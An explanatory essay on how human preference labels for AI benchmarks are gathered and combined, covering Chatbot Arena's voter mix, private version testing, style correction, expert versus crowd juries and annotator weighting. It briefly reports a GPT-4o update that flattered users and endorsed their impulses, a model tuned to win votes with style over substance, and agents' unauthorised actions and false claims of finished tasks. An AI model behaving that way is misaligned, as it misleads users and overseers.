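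Voters also became harder to please. Chen and colleagues followed 14 pairs of unchanged models that voters often compared in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, because the share also rose on easy English prompts. An influx of new voters doesn't seem to explain it either, because votes from the same identifiers became harsher over time.

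During 2024, "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs of models rose by about 14 percentage points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. Voters' rising standards should therefore have little effect on a leaderboard based on choosing the better answer. The caption contest's ratings of "funny" and "unfunny" could drift as the "both are bad" votes did, which is a good reason to compare captions only within a contest.

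### How the mix of voters decides the winner

Suppose 90% of voters prefer model A to model B by 55% to 45%, and the other 10% prefer B by 70% to 30%. Model A's share of all the votes is

$$0.9\times 0.55+0.1\times 0.30=0.525$$

A wins with 52.5% of the votes, although the smaller group clearly favours B. On Arena's scale, A is 17 points ahead overall, but B would be 147 points ahead on a leaderboard that counted only the smaller group's votes.

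More votes from the same mix of people don't give the smaller group more influence on the result. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of A's share is about 1.6 percentage points, so A's lead could be luck, while with 100,000 votes the standard error is about 0.16 points and A's win is almost certain. The extra votes make the estimate more precise, but it still describes a population in which nine people in ten belong to the larger group.

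A different mix can reverse the result. The two models tie if the smaller group casts 20% of the votes, and B wins if the group casts more. Even without new members, the group would cast 25% of the votes if its members voted three times as often as everyone else, and A's share would fall to 48.75%.

A 17-point lead is about the same as the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026. Fairly small differences in who votes could therefore reorder the top dozen models, even with enough votes to make random error negligible.

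If researchers know which group each voter belongs to, they can weight the groups by their share of the population that the leaderboard is meant to represent:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sum_g w_g\,p_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of group *g* that prefers A, and $w_g$ is the group's share of the population. If the smaller group makes up 10% of voters but 30% of the population, A's weighted share is 47.5% and B wins. The calculation is easy, but someone has to decide which population matters. For example, national census weights would be of little use to a company choosing a chatbot for hospital staff.

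### Changing the voters or changing the prompts

A leaderboard for a particular group can differ from the main one because the group has different tastes or because it asks different questions. Chiang and colleagues showed how much the questions matter by having GPT-4 Turbo judge GPT-4 against Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won on 96.7% of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53.3% of requests for film recommendations.

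The judge and the two models were the same in both cases. If a fifth of the prompts were about games and the rest about films, GPT-4 would lead by about 85 points. With the proportions reversed, it would lead by about 346.

Changes in the questions can also distort the scores of models that have left the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the prompts gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. When they withdrew one model before the shift, the ranking of all four came out differently, because the withdrawn model's old results no longer reflected what people were asking. They found that Arena had almost stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models.

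Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an Expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025, that uses the 5.5% of prompts with the most specific and demanding questions. It also describes separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law. Arena selects votes for these rankings based on the prompt, without checking voters' qualifications. A doctor and a worried patient could both ask a detailed question about drug interactions, and both votes would count. People who write expert questions probably know more than the average visitor, so the selection may also change whose votes are counted, but nobody can tell how much from the prompts alone.

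To isolate the effect of the voters, researchers need to show the same answers to different people. Chiang and colleagues did this with 160 comparisons of GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 2 13B and 160 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two Berkeley graduate students served as experts, spending three to five minutes on each comparison and checking facts with a search engine.

| Judges compared | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 |
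|---|---|---|
| Crowd and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues call the agreement between crowd and experts high and attribute most of the disagreement to voters who overlooked factual errors. But both groups usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo, so they would often agree by chance. The crowd chose it over Llama 2 in 81.2% of comparisons, and the first expert did in 89.4%. Two people who chose at those rates without reading the answers would agree about 75% of the time, slightly more than the crowd and this expert did.

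The same calculation for the other three crowd–expert pairings gives chance agreement of 67% to 73%, and actual agreement was 5 to 12 points higher. The estimates are rough because of ties, but they suggest that the study is better evidence that both groups prefer the same model overall than that they agree about individual answers. The study also dates from a time when models differed widely in quality, so their shared ranking of GPT-4 Turbo above Llama 2 is weak evidence of how the two groups would order the leading models of late 2026.

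### Panels with known ages and backgrounds

Some leaderboard operators recruit their voters in order to know who is judging. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow built the largest recent example, HUMAINE, at Prolific, a company that supplies paid study participants, and describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and balanced the sample across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics within each country.

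Participants each chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models. After at least three exchanges, they said which model was better overall and on four specific qualities, such as reasoning and communication style. The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and adjusts for the groups each voter belonged to, then weighted the groups to match census figures.

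Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Below it, the order depended heavily on age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In the United States, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth among the same age groups.

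Some of these shifts must be due to chance. Each group made roughly 2,000 comparisons, so each model appeared in only about 150 of them, and many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. But the ethnic and political groups were similar in size, and their rankings moved only about half as much, so random error is unlikely to explain the whole effect of age.

It's less clear that young and old people disagree about what makes a good answer. Participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may have asked about different things, and Magistral may be better at the subjects young people raised. Specialist leaderboards such as MedArena, for clinicians, and SciArena, for scientists, have the same problem because their voters also write their own questions. Petrova and colleagues could separate the two explanations by having older participants vote on younger participants' conversations.

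| Comparison | Same prompts? | Same voters? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge, games against films | No | Yes |
| Arena's Expert leaderboard against its main one | No | Partly |
| Berkeley students against the crowd | Yes | No |
| HUMAINE, younger against older participants | No | No |

A panel balanced by age can still be unbalanced in other ways. In a selection of HUMAINE votes that *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* analyses, the largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and the next largest 4,134. A simple count of those votes would mostly reflect the first group's preferences. Census weights can correct this, but only for traits the researchers recorded. Petrova and colleagues did not balance the panel by education or income.

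HUMAINE also shows that some qualities are hard to judge through open conversation. Participants' comparisons of the models on trust, ethics and safety ended in ties 65% of the time, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Someone who asks for a recipe probably learns little about how a model would handle a dangerous request.

### Writing answers that win votes

Voters can be swayed by how an answer looks as well as by what it says. Arena therefore adjusts most scores for style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model. For one feature, such as length, the formula in its original notation becomes

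$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(\theta_i-\theta_j)+\beta(x_i-x_j)]}}$$

where θ is a model's score, *x* is the length of its answer and β is how much voters reward extra length. Suppose two equally capable models differ only in that one writes 200 more words, and voters choose it 57% of the time. Without the correction, the wordier model would lead by 49 points. With it, the formula credits all 49 points to length and the models tie.

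The correction subtracts the average benefit of extra length, whether that length is padding or useful detail. It also can't adjust for a feature that nobody has measured, such as unjustified confidence. Style affects votes differently depending on the task, which is why Arena returned its web search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model customised to win human approval. The platform said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a special version (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the publicly released version, and changed its rules.

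Surge AI, a company that sells human data labelling, gives an example of the special version's style. When asked the time, the model replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer. Surge also reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them, and it describes those votes as wrong.

The 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Someone who chose between two answers by flipping a coin would disagree with the voters about half the time, so 52% would mean that the votes and Surge's judgements were practically unrelated. This could happen if voters were careless, or if the answers were so close that taste decided most votes. Surge's individual examples are stronger evidence. In one, voters preferred an answer that invented a statement by Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*, an error that anyone can check.

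### Testing many versions in private

Before releasing a model, a developer can enter several versions on Arena under codenames and see which one voters like best. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the period before the Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Developers could then publish the score of their favourite version and keep the others secret.

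Choosing the highest of several scores favours versions that were lucky. If *N* versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of σ, the best score will be too high by about

$$c_N\,\sigma$$

on average, where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. With 3,000 votes per version against evenly matched opponents, σ is about 6 points, so the best of fifty identical versions would appear about 14 points better than it is.

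This is close to the platform's own estimate. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from simulations, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

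Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. They entered the same small model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is harder to explain by chance.

When the versions really differ, most of the gain from choosing the best one can be genuine. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and σ is 6. The best of 27 will then score about 42 points above average. About 4 of those points are luck, and the other 38 come from Arena's voters preferring that version.

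LMArena therefore has a good argument that testing helps developers find better models, if "better" means better liked by its voters. Whether the chosen version is also better for a hospital or a school depends on how closely their staff resemble those voters, and LMArena can't determine that by collecting more votes. In September 2026, the top ten models were within about 15 points of one another, so an 11-point boost from luck could move a new model up several places until new votes corrected it.

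Arena has since tightened its rules. In September 2025, it began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after the public release. Its rules, as updated in April 2026, require a developer whose model has a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release (Arena, 2026). If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

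### Training on voters' questions and approval

Developers can also train on the questions and votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. Old questions are useful because people repeat them. In January 2025, voters repeated 7.3% of the previous month's questions word for word.

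To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena users. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on Arena questions | MMLU score |
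|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge stayed the same or fell slightly. LMArena replied that no human had voted in this experiment, so it didn't show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, since GPT-4o may reward the style of Arena data more than people do. The experiment also doesn't prove that the gain was worthless elsewhere, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether the trained models became better at conversation.

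OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, described earlier, is a clearer warning about training for approval, although user ratings were only one probable cause. Users had liked the update before launch, and voters comparing two replies could easily have favoured it too. People usually vote after a single exchange (conversations in the 2024 Arena data averaged 1.3 exchanges), but the harm from a chatbot that endorses every doubt and impulse may take weeks to appear.

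### Changes during 2026

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary conversations with a single chatbot into comparisons between two models, and in May it started counting the votes from them. These conversations involve longer and harder questions and more coding, so counting their votes changed the mix of prompts on the main leaderboard.

Voters also showed two new biases, favouring the answer on the left and models from the same company as the chatbot they had just been using. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model, as it does for style. The second bias could have given popular chatbots an advantage unrelated to the quality of the new answer, although some of that bias may have been a real preference for a consistent tone.

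In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The ranking relies on users' votes and their behaviour, such as whether they download the files an agent makes, express disapproval or ask it to try again. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

These measures reduce the influence of a quick impression, but they need careful design. Arena's first score for how well agents respond to correction counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that got everything right the first time earned nothing. Arena changed the formula in September 2026 to give credit for work that needed no correction.

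## Choosing, reporting and combining the labels

A benchmark's intended use often determines which label to choose. Someone building a program to help people enter the caption contest should test it on the editors' choices, because the editors decide what the magazine prints. A greeting card company needs to know what its customers find funny, whatever editors think. Kucharski gives the example of LIBOR, an interest rate calculated by averaging banks' estimates. Traders worked hard to predict that average, and for them it was the right answer by definition, even though it wasn't a true market rate.

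The choice is harder when a benchmark is meant to measure quality itself, with no particular customer in mind. Two eighteenth-century arguments, one for experts and one for crowds, are still the natural starting points.

### Hume's case for experts

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume argued that some people judge art better than others. A good judge has sound sense, notices fine details, has practice, has compared many works and is free from prejudice. Few people have all five qualities, and Hume took the "joint verdict" of those who do as the standard of taste.

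He illustrated the second quality with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Both men had noticed something the others missed, much as a professional translator notices a missing "not". Each detected only one of the two materials, which is a good reason to want several experts.

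The argument can look circular if it defines good jokes as those that good judges like, then identifies good judges by whether they like good jokes. Hume replied that whether someone has practice or a prejudice is a question of fact, which people can investigate even when they disagree. This reply works better for some of the five qualities than for others. A researcher can test whether an editor catches an allusion, but would struggle to show that an editor who has preferred understatement for twenty years is unprejudiced.

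Hume also limited the experts' authority. He thought some differences of taste were blameless. A reader's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard could decide between them. He also thought that comedy does not transfer easily between countries or periods, and that a critic must judge a work from the viewpoint of its intended audience. An editor following that advice would partly be predicting what the magazine's readers will enjoy. Hume's argument therefore supports the editor label best where editors have noticed something voters missed, and gives it little support where two attentive people like different jokes.

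### Condorcet's case for crowds

The mathematical case for crowds comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It has two conditions. Each voter must have the same chance *p* of being right, and that chance must be above one half. The voters must also be right or wrong independently of one another. The chance that a majority of *n* voters is right, for odd *n*, is then

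$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

and it approaches certainty as *n* grows.

Suppose one of two translations drops a "not", and each rater independently picks the faithful one 60% of the time. A majority of three raters is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98%. About 40 of these raters would match one expert who is right 90% of the time. A cheap crowd can therefore replace an expensive expert if its raters make their errors independently and each is right more than half the time.

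Voters' errors often don't cancel out. Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, report a question on which 74 people gave the most popular answer and only three gave the correct one. Adding more voters of the same kind would only have made the wrong answer seem more reliable.

Independence fails whenever something influences several voters at once, such as a shared education or the same misleading evidence. Secret voting doesn't prevent this. Panels of AI judges have the same weakness, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of its nine at about two independent votes. If every two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, then *n* judges provide about as much information as

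$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. By this formula, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce nine judges to two.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) answer these objections with a weaker theorem, summarised as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". It allows for questions that mislead most voters, if these are rarer than comparable questions that most voters get right. In the second case in the next table, raters are right 60% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest, which contain a deceptive idiom.

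| Raters | Majority right, no deceptive pairs | Majority right, one fifth deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 3 | 65% | 59% |
| 11 | 75% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

Adding raters still helps in the second case, but the crowd's accuracy can't exceed 80%, because a larger crowd's majority vote is more likely to be wrong on the deceptive pairs.

### Why the theorem doesn't settle a question of taste

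Both versions of the theorem assume that one option is correct before anyone votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions judgements of taste as a possible exception, since they may express desires, or there may be no fact that makes them correct. It also describes a related theorem about grades, such as a grade for a painting's beauty, but that theorem assumes the painting has a true grade.

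A benchmark designer could define the correct answer as the caption that most readers prefer. Condorcet's conditions are then easy to meet, because a reader picked at random is more likely than not to share the majority's preference, and random sampling makes the votes independent. But the same reasoning applies to editors, since a large panel of them would reliably find the caption that most editors prefer. The theorem therefore supports asking more people from whichever group the designer has chosen, but it doesn't help the designer choose between readers and editors.

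Crowd votes are a better target label when the voters are the people who will use the product. If each person votes for the chatbot reply they think serves them best, and is usually right, the majority vote tends to pick the reply that is better for most of them, even if no reply is best for everyone.

A majority vote ignores how strongly people feel. If 60 users slightly prefer a reply that the other 40 find offensive, the crowd label still favours it. Designers can address this by collecting ratings of strength as well as choices. Users can also misjudge what is good for them, as happened with OpenAI's flattering model, so designers can ask them again after they have used the product for a while. Neither step helps if the voters aren't the eventual users.

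### Shortlists, unanimity and full distributions

The caption contest already combines the two labels, since the editors choose from a shortlist based on crowd votes. To estimate how many good captions the shortlist leaves out, the editors could read 100 random captions from the 5,900 outside a shortlist of 100. If they wanted exactly one of these as a finalist, the estimate would be 59 such captions among the 5,900. The 95% interval would run from about 2 to 320, so the editors would need to repeat the check over many weeks.

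Requiring several experts to agree gives cleaner labels but an easier test. On a pair where 90% of experts prefer the same caption, three random experts will be unanimous 73% of the time. Where only 60% prefer it, they will be unanimous 28% of the time. Keeping only unanimous pairs therefore removes most of the close ones. Among the 60% pairs that remain, the label still contradicts most experts' preference 23% of the time, compared with 35% if all such pairs are kept and labeled by a majority of three.

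A designer can also keep all the votes instead of reducing them to one winner. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which treats annotators as voters, calls a single winning answer a hard label and a spread of answers a soft label. It describes soft labels as especially natural where the right answer is subjective.

Suppose half the voters rate one caption somewhat funny and half rate it unfunny, while a quarter rate another caption funny and the rest rate it unfunny. Both captions average 1.5 on the contest's scale, but only the second has any "funny" votes.

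Soft labels also allow a finer score than pairwise accuracy. If a share *s* of voters prefers caption A and the model predicts a share *q*, one simple penalty is $(q-s)^2$. When 55% of voters prefer A, predictions of 90% and 60% both count as correct under pairwise accuracy, but the first gets a penalty of 0.12 and the second 0.0025. A soft label shows how many people disagreed but not who they were, and researchers can't build one for the editors while the magazine keeps their individual votes private.

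### Stating who is on the jury

The jury learning system that Gordon and colleagues built for toxic comments requires its operator to state whose votes count. It works in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, using the text, the annotator's past ratings and groups such as age or political affiliation.
2. Choose who fills the seats on a jury, such as six women and six men.
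3. Draw annotators at random to fill those seats, predict each one's rating and average the predictions.
4. Repeat the draw 100 times and take the median jury's verdict, noting how many juries would have decided differently.

On a scale from 0 to 4, jury learning's predictions differed from annotators' ratings by an average of 0.61 points. A standard model that made one prediction for everybody was off by 0.90, and a version that used only annotators' group memberships was off by 0.81. Most of the gain therefore came from modeling individuals, which is a good reason not to treat any group as having a single opinion. The standard model was also much worse for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, than for Asian annotators, with an error of 0.83. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

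When moderators chose their own juries, the comments whose classification changed were mostly divisive. Two annotators disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others.

For captions, suppose that 60% of readers prefer caption A and 75% of editors prefer caption B. A jury with *e* editors and 12 − *e* readers will on average give A

$$0.25e+0.6(12-e)$$

votes. With three editors A gets 6.15 votes and wins, and with four it gets 5.8 and loses. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change in the jury that reverses a verdict, which here is a single seat. A designer who published that result would show readers how much the label depends on a debatable choice.

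The system doesn't make that choice fair. Gordon and colleagues warn that an operator could pick a biased jury, or blame the jury for decisions that a company should answer for. They recommend publishing the jury's composition. The system also needs personal information about annotators, which creates a privacy risk. The caption contest's data don't include this information.

Some newer methods don't need an operator to name the groups. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorts annotators into clusters by how often they agree, trains on each cluster's labels, and combines the clusters only at the final prediction. This method predicted labels better than training on majority votes or modelling every annotator separately. Clustering could reveal groups of caption voters with different tastes, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each cluster.

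*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses "jury" in a different sense, to mean the AI judges that its system predicts will be most reliable for each item. These juries agreed with human experts more closely than single judges or fixed panels did. Because the experts' judgement is the only target, selecting judges this way makes the system better at predicting an expert label but doesn't represent other tastes.

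### How reliability weights can silence a minority

Giving more weight to reliable raters seems better than counting every vote equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the true answers. Their example used patients' medical records, where a true answer usually exists even if nobody has recorded it reliably.

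The method alternates between two steps. It estimates the true answers from the votes, then estimates each rater's accuracy from how often they gave those answers. It repeats both steps, now giving accurate raters more weight, until the estimates settle. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a simple version, the one-coin model, in which each rater *j* has a single accuracy $p_j$. If captions A and B start out equally likely to be right, then

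$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\sum_{j\text{ chose }A}\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}-\sum_{j\text{ chose }B}\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

A rater with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.2, and one with 50% accuracy has a weight of zero.

Suppose ten readers judge 200 pairs of captions. In 100 pairs, both captions are the same kind of joke, and all ten readers favor the same one, each choosing it 90% of the time. Each of the other 100 pairs has a pun and a dry joke. Eight readers choose the pun 90% of the time, and the other two choose the dry joke 90% of the time.

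The majority usually picks the pun, so the method treats the pun as the true answer. It estimates the eight pun-lovers' accuracy at about 90%. The other two score 90% on the first set and 10% on the second, or 50% overall, so the method gives their votes almost no weight, even on the first 100 pairs, where they judge as well as anyone. If every pair had set a pun against a dry joke, their accuracy would be about 10% and their weight −2.2, and the method would count their votes for the dry joke as evidence for the pun.

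Someone who clicked at random would also have an accuracy of 50%. But the two fans of dry humour choose the same caption 82% of the time, while two random clickers do so only half the time. The Dawid–Skene method can't use that pattern to recognise a second taste, because it assumes one true answer per pair. Tian and Zhu, in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, distinguish objective tasks, where this assumption holds, from tasks on which several schools of thought can be valid.

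An older reliability model made good annotators look poor when they merely disagreed systematically. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a successor that estimates a separate true answer for each group of annotators while still filtering out spam. In simulations, it recovered most of the minority's answers, although the minority supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority. It was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and lost about another four percentage points as the share of spam rose from zero to 25%.

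It is often impossible to tell which kind of disagreement real data contains. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) examines five people's judgements of whether political tweets contained arguments with unstated parts. When the other four annotators were unanimous, one annotator disagreed with them 16.5% of the time, while another did so only 1.4% of the time. The labels don't show whether the frequent dissenter was careless or had a valid minority reading.

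For subjective tasks, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests giving dissenters more weight, for example by assigning higher quality scores to annotators from minority groups or more weight to a statement that only one person flags as problematic. This protects minority views, but the weights then reflect a decision about whose opinion matters and no longer measure accuracy, so anyone who uses them in a benchmark should disclose this.

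### A report with both labels

A benchmark that needs to serve both audiences can score every pair under both labels. Suppose a designer takes 1,000 caption pairs and has a panel of editors and a large sample of readers judge all of them. A second editor panel and a second reader sample, each the same size as the first, then repeat the work to show how stable each label is. Two invented models get these results, with 95% margins of error:

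| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Editor label, all 1,000 pairs | 68.4% ± 2.9 | 76.9% ± 2.6 |
| Crowd label, all 1,000 pairs | 79.2% ± 2.5 | 67.9% ± 2.9 |
| The 700 pairs on which the groups agree | 84.0% ± 2.7 | 82.0% ± 2.8 |
| The 300 pairs on which they disagree: share siding with editors | 32.0% ± 5.3 | 65.0% ± 5.4 |
| Average of the two labels' scores | 73.8% ± 1.9 | 72.4% ± 2.0 |

Model B is clearly better at predicting editors' choices and model A at predicting readers' choices, although their average scores are about the same. Where editors and readers agree, the models perform about equally well.

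The average hides this for a mathematical reason. When the groups disagree about a pair, any choice is right under one label and wrong under the other, so a model always earns exactly half a point. If the groups agree on a share *s* of pairs and the model's accuracy on those is *a*, then

$$\text{average}=sa+\frac{1-s}{2}$$

The model's choices on the disputed pairs don't appear in the formula, so a model that always sided with the editors and one that always sided with the readers would get the same average if they did equally well on the other 700 pairs.

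The designer should also report an interval for the gap between the models, because both answered the same questions. If the models chose different captions in 300 of the 1,000 pairs, A's lead under the crowd label is 11.3 ± 3.3 points and B's lead under the editor label is 8.5 ± 3.4 points. These margins hold only if the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a cartoon, the designer should resample whole contests, which will usually give wider intervals.

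The repeated judgements help to explain the 300 disagreements:

| Panels compared | Pairs on which they chose the same caption |
|---|---|
| Two editor panels | 86% |
| Two reader samples | 94% |
| Editors and readers | 70% |

If random errors are spread evenly over the pairs, these figures mean that about 7.6% of the editor labels and 3.1% of the crowd labels are wrong. Editors and readers with identical underlying preferences would then agree on about 90% of pairs. They agree on only 70%, so noise can't explain most of the disagreement. After correction for these errors, their underlying preferences still differ on about a quarter of the pairs. Because some editor labels are wrong, a model that predicted the editors' underlying preferences perfectly would still score only about 92% against those labels.

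The remaining disagreement could come from taste or from missed jokes. The designer could check by running a test like the *Moby-Dick* one on the 300 disputed pairs. If readers who knew the allusions mostly agreed with the editors, part of model A's lead under the crowd label would have come from predicting which jokes people miss.
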